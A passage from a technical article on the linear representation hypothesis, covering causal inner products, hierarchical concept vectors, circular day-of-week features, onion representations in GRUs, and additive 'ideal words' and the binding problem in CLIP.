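Setting $M = \Sigma^{-1}$ satisfies both equations, because $M\Sigma M$ is then $M$. Other choices are possible, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for picking a unique one.

In the four-word example,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -4\\ -4 & 8\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4\\-4\end{pmatrix}$$

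This is the steering direction (1, −1), recovered from the output table alone.

### Results for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model from 2023. Most of the concepts came from the analogy collection BATS, four used translations, and one used pairs of common and rare synonyms. Every word had to be a single token, which ruled out "princess" because it splits into "prin" and "cess". This left between 4 and 63 pairs per concept.

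They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the vectors in its word pairs. To test a pair, they left it out of the average and measured how far its difference pointed along the average of the others. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with the concept's direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

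This control is weaker than Fournier and colleagues' shuffled pairs. The concept thing⇒color, with pairs such as "ant" and "black", passed the test, but possibly only because colour words lie in one region of the space.

Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, but related ones, such as the verb forms, were not. Near-right angles mean little by themselves, because two random directions in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/64. Comparing the causal inner product with the ordinary dot product is more informative. The dot product did almost as well in LLaMA-2, but in Gemma-2B, a model from Google, only the causal inner product still reflected the concepts' meanings.

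The French⇒Spanish direction also separated the context vectors of French and Spanish Wikipedia texts, but the male⇒female direction did not. In the steering experiment, adding the male⇒female direction to the context vector of "Long live the" changed the most likely next word from "king" to "queen". For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely next word became "woman", followed by "queen".

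This is a weaker test than it seems, because the change in the log-odds between two words depends only on the added vector and the words' output vectors, not on the context. Once we know the output vectors are aligned, the effect on "queen" and "king" follows by arithmetic. If the vector were added at an earlier layer, the non-linear layers after it could change its effect, but Park and colleagues didn't study intermediate layers.

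### "Is an animal" as a vector

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word differs from "tiger" only in not being an animal. Bhalla and colleagues raised this difficulty about negative weights. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to concepts without counterfactual pairs in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

They require that adding the vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to a context raises the probability of animal words without changing the odds between different animals. All animal words must then have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. If "cat" had a larger one than "dog", adding the vector would favour "cat". The same reasoning applies to all the other words. There are therefore only two values, and a suitable choice of origin makes one of them zero:

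$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal}\\ 0 & \text{if it is not}\end{cases} \qquad b > 0$$

Here $g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma)$ is the output vector after subtracting the vocabulary's average and *whitening*. Whitening changes the coordinates so that the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product. Because members have a definite value, the concept has a length as well as a direction, so it can be added to or subtracted from other concepts. For example, the contrast mammal⇒bird is $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{mammal}}$.

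The zero for non-animals is partly a convention. Subtracting the same vector from every output vector leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we could just as well give animals 0 and everything else $-b$. If we place the origin at the vocabulary's average, non-animals fall near 0 because most words aren't animals, and the positive end of such a concept is the less common one.

This answers the question of negative weights more precisely. If animals have the value 1 and non-animals have the value 0, subtracting one unit of "animal" from "dog" gives 0, the value of a non-animal. Subtracting it from "table" gives −1, which no word should have, so "minus animal" doesn't make sense in a description of a table. For mammal⇒bird, both signs make sense because a minus sign reverses the contrast.

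Contexts are different, because subtracting $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ from a context makes an animal word less likely next, whatever its probability was before. The context "My favourite piece of furniture is the" could well contain a negative amount of "animal". In CLIP's formula for choosing a caption, the image takes the place of the context. By analogy, a negative weight on "animal" in an image's code could mean that the image makes CLIP less likely to choose captions about animals. That would help explain CLIP's predictions, even though it wouldn't describe what is in the picture.

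### Categories inside categories

If changing "animal" must not affect the odds between mammals and birds, then $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ has to be at right angles to whatever distinguishes them. Park and colleagues proved, among other things, that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" have a cosine of 0.8 because they share the animal part, and Park and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders may struggle to separate such similar features. They suggest one atom for "animal" and further atoms for what each subcategory adds, which would let us write "mammal" as the positive sum (2, 0, 0) + (0, 1, 0). If the atoms were ordinary words, isolating (0, 1, 0) would require subtracting "animal" from "mammal".

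Their tests used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out nouns scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, the held-out words' scores dropped to about 0, so the method doesn't find a category vector for just any group of words.

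The steering results fit the hypothesis better on average than for individual word pairs. Adding the plant⇒animal vector raised the log-odds of animal over plant words by an average of 5.13 and lowered the log-odds of reptile over mammal words by an average of only 0.06. But the reptile–mammal change had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often shifted by a factor of about three.

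Testing for right angles between categories requires more careful controls. The cosine between a parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to zero, as predicted, but it was also close to zero with shuffled vectors, because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal and so the two estimates share data. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones gave cosines of around −0.2.

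### Objections and revised versions

The online article *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges both papers. It argues that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't, and so do the polytopes, shapes that represent a set of categories with one corner for each. Yao and colleagues cite a related argument by Golechha and colleagues that whitening can itself produce nearly right angles. The separate samples partly address this objection for parent and child categories. The 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 had no comparable control, so their right angles are weaker evidence about what the model has learned.

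The hierarchy may also have a simpler explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) predicts the geometry from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec, the first principal components separate broad branches of WordNet and later ones separate finer branches, and language models show the same pattern. The paper concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from concept directions at exact right angles.

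Other work tries to remove the restriction to word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept such as truthfulness matches no particular pair of tokens, and that one pair can differ in several concepts at once. Its framework goes beyond binary concepts with single-token pairs by using maximum likelihood, a statistical method that finds the values that make the observed data most probable. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies the intermediate layers instead of the output table and includes names of several tokens, such as Babe Ruth in the category "baseball player".

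*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces concept vectors with regions. Each attribute has a direction, and a word has the attribute if its vector lies far enough along that direction. The vectors that meet this condition fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap, so each added attribute narrows it. For example, "animal" might need one condition and "animal that flies" might need two. Concepts ordered this way form a lattice, which means that any two concepts have a most specific concept that covers both and a most general concept that falls under both. The paper reports that word vectors follow this structure in parts of WordNet.

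If a concept is a region, "not an animal" doesn't need a negative vector, because it is everything outside the region for "animal". But the proposal gives less support to methods like SpLiCE, because knowing that a vector lies inside the region for "bird" isn't enough to write it as a sum.

### Why next-word training could align the pairs

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) asked why differences for the same concept should be parallel. In their simplified model of text, every token corresponds to a unique set of answers to yes-or-no questions. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender. Each context and each token has its own vector, which training can adjust freely. The model has no transformer, so the explanation doesn't depend on the network's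 architecture.

One of Jiang and colleagues' proofs resembles the explanations for word2vec. If the odds of "female" against "male" are the same in every context that does not determine gender, the differences for gender are parallel, apart from directions tied to contexts that do. This condition holds when the concepts are independent of each other, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language.

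Their main proof relies on gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly makes small changes that lower the loss. Let $v$ be the difference between the output vectors of a pair such as "queen" and "king", and let $w_1$ and $w_0$ be context vectors that settle the gender as female and male. The wrong word should have a probability of zero, so training lowers

$$e^{-v\cdot w_1} + e^{\,v\cdot w_0}$$

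No finite $v$ brings this to zero, so $v$ keeps growing. If $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_0 = (0, -1)$, the loss becomes $e^{-v_1} + e^{-v_2}$. With very small steps, each entry of $v$ grows from its starting value $a$ to $\log(t + e^a)$ after training time $t$. For two word pairs, differences that start at right angles, at (3, 0) and (0, 3), reach about (4.8, 4.6) and (4.6, 4.8) at $t = 100$, with a cosine above 0.99. Their directions become nearly the same because the final direction depends only on the contexts, which all the pairs share.

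If training also changes the context vectors, and all the vectors start at right angles with equal lengths, the difference between the contexts ends up parallel to the differences between the words. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were all at least 0.97. Jiang and colleagues compared LLaMA-2's context vectors for the same sentences in two languages. The average difference was more similar to the matching output direction than to unrelated ones, though the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

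The proof covers one concept at a time and only part of next-word training. It also assumes that some contexts rule an answer out completely and that tokens match sets of concepts one-to-one, though real tokens often have several meanings. Linear structure still appeared in further simulations that left out some contexts and combinations of concepts, so not all of the assumptions are essential.

CLIP's training differs in ways that affect both results. The cancellation behind the probe theorem still works, because for a given image the log-odds between two captions are $s\,I\cdot(T_1 - T_2)$. But this doesn't establish whether the differences between captions are parallel. CLIP also has no fixed table of outputs for calculating $\Sigma$. Its vectors all have length 1 and its scale factor $s$ is capped, so the unlimited growth in the proof by Jiang and colleagues can't happen in the joint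 space. Jiang and colleagues expect their ideas to extend beyond language but restrict their results to language models.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

Yao and colleagues ask which of these claims would survive if we described the same activations in different coordinates. Suppose a model has two concepts, "cat" and "outdoors", and we replace every activation $h$ with $Ah$, where

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

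| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Difference made by one unit of "cat" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Difference made by one unit of "outdoors" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Probe for "cat" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe for "outdoors" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Activation with 2 "cat" and 1 "outdoors" | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

The concepts have not changed. The activation is still 2 "cat" plus 1 "outdoors", and the probe for "cat" still gives 2, since (1, −1)·(3, 1) = 2. But the cosine between the two differences has risen from 0 to 0.71, and the cosine between the difference for "cat" and its probe has fallen from 1 to 0.71.

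In general, a change of coordinates $A$ takes differences from $v$ to $Av$ and probes from $w$ to $A^{-\top}w$. In a sum, the atoms change like differences and the weights stay the same. Yao and colleagues prove that, without an inner product, no rule can turn every probe into a matching difference consistently in all coordinates. The causal inner product is one choice. When the output vectors change to $A\gamma$, their covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so $\Sigma^{-1}\gamma_W$ is multiplied by $A^{-\top}$, as a context direction should be.

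So evidence for one form of the hypothesis doesn't automatically support another. Yet according to Lee and colleagues, papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders alike.

The same problem can arise within a single study. Yao and colleagues give the example of work by Arditi and colleagues on how language models refuse requests, which uses one vector in two separate interventions. One adds the vector at its full length, and the other removes everything that lies along its direction. The vector's length matters only in the first. Both interventions work, but together they are weaker evidence for a single "refusal direction" than they appear to be.

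One objection is that a trained model has particular coordinates, so its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that researchers must then show that the angles recur in other training runs before drawing more general conclusions.

Whether a vector lies inside a cone doesn't depend on the coordinates either, but the best approximate sum can. Suppose the target is (2, 1.5) in the original coordinates and only one word is allowed. "Cat" is the better choice, with a cosine of 0.80 against 0.60 for "outdoors". In the new coordinates the target is (3.5, 1.5), and "outdoors" is better, with 0.93 against 0.92. SpLiCE and sparse autoencoders both minimise this kind of distance, so the words or atoms they select can depend on the coordinates. The coordinates are less arbitrary in CLIP's joint space than in a language model's output table, because CLIP compares images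 with text by their cosines, and applying $A$ there would change its predictions.

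## Days of the week and other features that one direction cannot hold

One direction can represent a contrast with two ends, such as male⇒female, but the days of the week form a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that several language models arrange the seven days in a circle, which needs two dimensions. Researchers have since debated whether such circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis or only the assumption that every feature is a single direction.

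### Seven days on a circle

Put Monday at (1, 0) and space the other days evenly, with 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees between neighbours.

| Day | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

The dot product with any direction rises over one half of the circle and falls over the other, so no direction puts the days in calendar order. Along the second axis, the order from highest to lowest is Wednesday, Tuesday, Thursday, Monday, Friday, Sunday, Saturday. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value on the first axis.

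Adding a constant vector $v$ can't take each day to the next either. Seven additions would have to lead back to the starting day, so $7v = 0$ and $v$ would have to be zero. A rotation by 51.4 degrees does move each day to the one after it.

We can still recognise each day with a linear probe, but each day needs its own. For example, the dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

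The average of Monday and Tuesday is (0.81, 0.39), which points exactly between them and lies slightly inside the circle. All seven days sum to (0, 0), even though every weight is positive. Positive sums can also produce the opposite of a day, as when 0.555 Thursday plus 0.555 Friday gives (−1, 0), or minus Monday.

In real activations, the days also share a component. Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component usually measures intensity, which determines the circle's radius, and that the circle lies in the second and third, so the whole shape is a cone. If we add a third entry of 1 for the shared component, Monday becomes (1, 0, 1) and the average of all seven days becomes (0, 0, 1), which could mean "a day of the week, but none in particular". No positive sum of the days can now equal minus Monday, which is (-1, 0, -1), because a positive sum never has a negative third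 entry.

The weights are still ambiguous. Both 0.31 Monday + 0.69 Wednesday and 0.69 Tuesday + 0.31 Thursday give about (0.15, 0.67, 1). Each code uses two days and has a total weight of one, so sparsity and total weight don't distinguish them. Peng and colleagues keep codes unique by imposing a condition that a dictionary like this fails if an input may contain two or more concepts.

### How to find a two-dimensional feature

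Two numbers in an activation could simply be two separate features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet one of two conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The parts are never active together, as when each breed of dog has an axis of its own.

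Days of the week arranged on a circle can't be split in either way. The two coordinates aren't independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0, and no rotation gives each day its own axis.

Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. To compute the separability index, they rotate the feature to make its parts as independent as possible, then measure how much information one part still gives about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A feature that can't be split should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Seven exact points on a circle would have a mixture index of 2/7, because a line can pass through at most two of them.

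Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. Two atoms could span the circle's plane, but most points would then need both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An autoencoder will therefore probably learn many atoms that point in similar directions. The researchers grouped atoms by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored the results. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

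Engels and colleagues first picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye. Among 1,000 groups, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th by combined score, but months ranked 105th when the scores were combined another way. The researchers found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### Do models calculate with the circle?

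To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". They wrote similar prompts about months of the year.

| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12 correct answers, so GPT-2 can't do the task even though it has both circles.

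For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the day's token to a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of it with the average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the average log-odds of the new day's answer over the original one were 2.58, or about 13 to 1. When they used the plane found by the sparse autoencoder instead, the average was 2.01.

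These interventions show that the model uses the starting day held in the circle, but not how it adds "two days" to that day. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes the models as rotating the circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different method in Llama-3.1-8B. To work out "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers and then converts 14 into February.

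The model does the addition in layer 18 at the end of the prompt, but a circle for the answer reliably appears at that position only in layers 22 to 25. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such transfers gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for days, months and hours. When they copied from a question about months into a sum instead, the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, over 60% of the time.

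The model does use circles for the addition, but those circles represent numbers. One has a period of 10, so 4 and 14 share a position, and others have periods of 2 and 5. The model seems to use the calendar circles only for input and output, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, which Engels and colleagues didn't test.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested a test of whether a circle is one feature or several. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the representation is probably continuous, which favours treating the circle as one feature. Engels and colleagues reported such a result for Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lies closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026)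 found that distances along curves fitted through activations match distances between the resulting output distributions.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the days form a continuous circle. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps. When they did this in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. It changed smoothly only when they intervened in layer 28, near the end of the model.

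They also repeated the time-of-day test. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size outside the circle's plane, along the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

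Prompts that left two days possible didn't fill the gaps between days either. For prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most activations stayed near the line from the centre to one of the two days. When the prompt favoured neither day, activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when it gave one day as certain.

So half Monday plus half Tuesday is a vector between the two, but it may not represent "Monday or Tuesday" in the model. This agrees with the earlier experiment in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a mixture of two countries usually turned into one of them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the output tokens for day names contribute to the steps, and that there may be gaps between days because there are only seven.

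### How a model counts the characters in a line

A character count can take many more values than the day of the week. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisted curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance. Replacing the count within these six dimensions was enough to change where the model broke the line. A linear probe can still predict the count from the activation after layer 1, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, because the count rises fairly steadily along one direction while the curve bends in others.

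Representing the count in one dimension would have two drawbacks. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a ray, the vectors for high counts would have to be far longer than those for low counts, but transformers normalise vector lengths. And if the count and the line width were each represented in one dimension, the dot product that attention takes between them would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line. If the counts lie on a curve, an attention head can rotate them so that each one matches a slightly larger width, and the dot product then peaks just before the line is full.

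A positive code describes this curve well. Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary atoms that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. For most counts, two atoms are active at once, and a positive sum of neighbouring atoms comes close to the curve. Points between two of these atoms stand for real counts, unlike the points between two days. The count depends on the relative size of the two weights, so neither atom alone is enough to determine it.

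Other representations may need a surface rather than a curve. *Sky sphere representation in language models* describes such a surface for 38 objects in the night sky, in layer 66 of Mistral Large 2.

### Networks that store position as size

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious exception. The researchers trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. A GRU is a network that reads one symbol at a time and stores the whole sequence in one vector. Even the smallest GRU, with a 48-entry vector, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

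If each position had its own subspace, we could change the third symbol by replacing only the part of the vector in the third position's subspace. Csordás and colleagues trained a rotation to find such subspaces, first for single symbols and then for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table shows how often each intervention produced the intended sequence.

| Entries in the vector | Subspace per symbol | Subspace per pair | Scaled symbol vectors |
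|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Both linear methods failed on networks of the two smallest sizes. The search itself can find subspaces in networks this small, since it succeeded on a version trained without feeding each output back in as the next input.

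The smallest networks appear to use the same direction for a symbol at every position and to record the position by its size. In a simplified version, let "a" be (1, 0) and "b" be (0, 1), and give the three positions the weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "a, b, a" is then

$$1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.01\,(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.1)$$

The network outputs the largest symbol, "a", and removes it, leaving (0.01, 0.1), where "b" is now the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. The last column of the table shows an intervention based on this idea, which subtracts the old symbol's vector and adds the new one's, both scaled for the position.

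The onion vector is a positive sum of symbol directions, the same form that Conceptor and SpLiCE use. But its weights encode order, so a weight of 0.1 on "b" means that "b" comes second. Reading the weights as amounts would be a mistake even if a decomposition had the right atoms and the right positive weights.

It isn't clear how far this result extends. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, which is a lot for 48 or 64 dimensions, and the larger networks did use linear subspaces. The scaled intervention works on those networks too, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses onion representations. These representations also suit only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since language models also have many more features than dimensions, but they didn't test this.

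### Does linear mean one-dimensional?

Olah replied to Engels and colleagues that "linear" should describe how features combine, not how many dimensions each one has. His two conditions for linearity are that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes its intensity but not its meaning.

A circle can meet both conditions. Suppose a third axis measures how formal a text is. A mention of Tuesday in a text with two units of formality is then

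$$(0.62,\ 0.78,\ 0) + (0,\ 0,\ 2) = (0.62,\ 0.78,\ 2)$$

The day takes up two dimensions, but it adds to formality like any other feature. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense, and they write the activation as

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

where each $f_i$ is a short vector, such as a position on the circle, and the matrix $V_i$ places it in the activation space. If every $f_i$ is a single number, this is the additive form from before. Yao and colleagues likewise count a subspace with several dimensions as a linear feature.

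I find no conflict between circles and this wider version. But the onion representation fails Olah's second condition, because scaling the first "a" from 1 to 0.1 moves it to second place rather than making it weaker.

### What would count against the wider version

The wider version of the hypothesis could never be proved wrong if a feature could have any number of dimensions. We could call the entire activation one feature, and the sum would always be correct because its only term would be the activation itself. Engels and colleagues avoid this by requiring features to be low-dimensional, impossible to split and nearly at right angles to one another, though they measure whether a feature can be split as a matter of degree.

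With such limits, the wider version can be tested. If features add, the text before a day's name should shift all seven days together without rotating or distorting the circle. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 32,799 excerpts of web text by swapping the day at the end of each. The seven points mostly moved together, with some change in scale. Subtracting each excerpt's average reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 times the circle's radius. These results fit addition well, though not perfectly.

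The other prediction is that scaling a feature changes only its strength. This is consistent with the activations that moved towards the centre as a prompt became less certain. To contradict it in a large model, researchers would have to show that changing only a vector's length changes which concept the model uses, as in the small GRUs. Failing to find a linear subspace is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed it. Csordás and colleagues have a stronger case because they also found a non-linear intervention that worked.

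Redefining terms can still protect the hypothesis from such results. Lewis Smith, who wrote the online essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts in a discussion of it that a mechanism that is hard to describe with linear directions would be evidence against the strong version. Smith adds that a vaguer definition of "feature" could rescue the hypothesis, and that this move is common. Csordás and colleagues, for instance, could convert their onion vectors into separate features with a non-linear procedure. If any such conversion counted, even onion representations would count as linear. A fair test therefore has to specify how many dimensions a feature may have and how it may be read before anyone looks at the activations.

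## What adding embeddings captures in CLIP and what it loses

If CLIP's text vectors combine by addition, the vector for "red car" should be a vector for "red" plus a vector for "car", and the same "red" vector should work in "red house". Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* on phrases that combine an attribute with an object. The sums work fairly well for single objects, but when there are two objects, they can't represent which attribute belongs to which.

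### One vector per attribute and per object

Trager and colleagues didn't use CLIP's vector for the word "red" on its own. They embedded every combination of attribute and object in a list and took averages:

$$u_0 = \text{average of all phrases}, \qquad u_{\text{red}} = \text{average of all "red" phrases} - u_0$$

The vector for "car" comes from all the "car" phrases in the same way, and the sum $u_0 + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{car}}$ approximates "red car". These averages minimize the total squared error for sums of this form. Trager and colleagues call the resulting vectors *ideal words*.

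Suppose CLIP embeds "blue car" at (0, 0), "blue house" at (0, 2), "green car" at (2, 0) and "green house" at (2, 4). If "green house" meant only a house that is green, it would be at (2, 2), but it also suggests a greenhouse. The four points average (1, 1.5). The vector for "green" is the average of the two green points minus this overall average, which is (1, 0.5), and the vector for "house" is likewise (0, 1.5). Adding both to the overall average gives (2, 3.5), which is closer to (2, 2) than the original embedding is. Averaging over more objects brings the sum closer still. When Trager and colleagues gave such sums to Stable Diffusion, "green" described the colour of the house, whereas in the ordinary prompt it changed the meaning of "house".

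Subtracting $u_0$ has the same effect as centring in SpLiCE, so an ideal word represents only how a colour differs from the others in the list.

The table shows how far the sums are from the true phrase vectors for 28,175 phrases from MIT States and 192 from a shoe dataset. For comparison, the "real words" column uses the average of CLIP's own vectors for the attribute and the object.

| Encoder and phrases | Error, ideal words | Error, real words | Distance between phrases |
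|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, MIT States | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Trained, shoes | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Untrained, MIT States | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Untrained, shoes | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Real words approximate a phrase's embedding much less well than ideal words do. For shoes, the average of the real words' embeddings is almost as far from the phrase's embedding as the embedding of another phrase from the list. This matters for SpLiCE because its atoms are real words and phrases, although SpLiCE can adjust its weights, while this test uses fixed ones.

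Trager and colleagues conclude from the lower rows that the vectors already add up before training. Phrases built from one template share most of their words, and even a random network gives them related vectors. But untrained vectors are also close together, which makes their errors small. Relative to the distance between phrases, the sums fit the trained encoder better. The paper describes all these numbers as average squared distances, which can't be right for the last row. Using $u_0$ for every phrase would give an error of 0.07, half the value in the last column, and the error with ideal words can't be larger than that. So the numbers can't be used to calculate what share of the variation the sums explain.

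Words that share no text are better evidence of learned structure. The vectors for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" form a roughly regular shape in the trained encoder but not in the untrained one. Idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple" fit the sums less well than ordinary phrases do.

### Classification, debiasing and retrieval

MIT States has 115 adjectives and 245 objects. Comparing an image with every pair takes 28,175 text vectors. With ideal words it takes 360, because a pair's score is the sum of a score for the adjective and a score for the object.

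| Correct adjective and object | MIT States | Shoes |
|---|---|---|
| A vector for every pair | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| Real words | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 10.8% |

Random guessing would score 0.004% and 0.5%. On MIT States, the sums score higher than the phrases they approximate, perhaps because averaging removes quirks of individual phrases. But all the scores are low, so a sum can match CLIP's accuracy here without being very accurate.

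The same averaging can remove an unwanted association. To classify water birds and land birds regardless of background, Trager and colleagues embedded each bird label together with several backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 45.3% to 64.6%. For hair colour in celebrity portraits, accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 72.8% to 83.9%. A more elaborate method reached 68.8% on the birds but only 76.1% on hair colour.

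The retrieval test looked for a particular item of clothing, known from five photographs, in a scene described in words. For a shirt, the search vector was

$$u(\text{"a person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch"}) - \bar v_{\text{shirts}} + \bar v_{\text{this shirt}}$$

where the last two terms are averages of image vectors. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct image, times 100. The method scored 37.0, compared with 28.4 for an earlier method that trains a new token for each item. Without the subtraction, it scored only 22.1. A negative weight is useful here, though it doesn't mean that shirts are absent. It cancels what all photographs of shirts have in common, including the fact that they are images.

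### Two captions with the same sum

Trager and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the sums are exact if and only if CLIP treats the parts of a phrase as independent given the image. Independence is reasonable for a picture of one red car, but it fails if a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere and the caption names one of them at random. "Red" and "cube" each have a probability of 1/2, so independence would give "red cube" a probability of 1/4, although the correct value is 1/2. It would also give 1/4 to "red sphere", which isn't in the picture.

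Matching attributes to the right objects is called the *binding problem*. If a caption's vector is the sum of its words, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{"red cube and blue sphere"} &= u_0 + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{sphere}}\\
\text{"blue cube and red sphere"} &= u_0 + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{sphere}}
\end{aligned}$$

The two sums have the same terms in a different order, so the two captions have the same vector. No choice of weights can distinguish them, because the correct code is the same for both.

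Phrases such as "black dog" in SpLiCE's dictionary look like a solution. But if the vector for "red cube" is itself $u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}}$, adding "red cube" to "blue sphere" gives the same total as before. Phrases can separate the captions only if their vectors contain something beyond the sum. Let $b$ be this extra part for each phrase. The difference between the two captions is then

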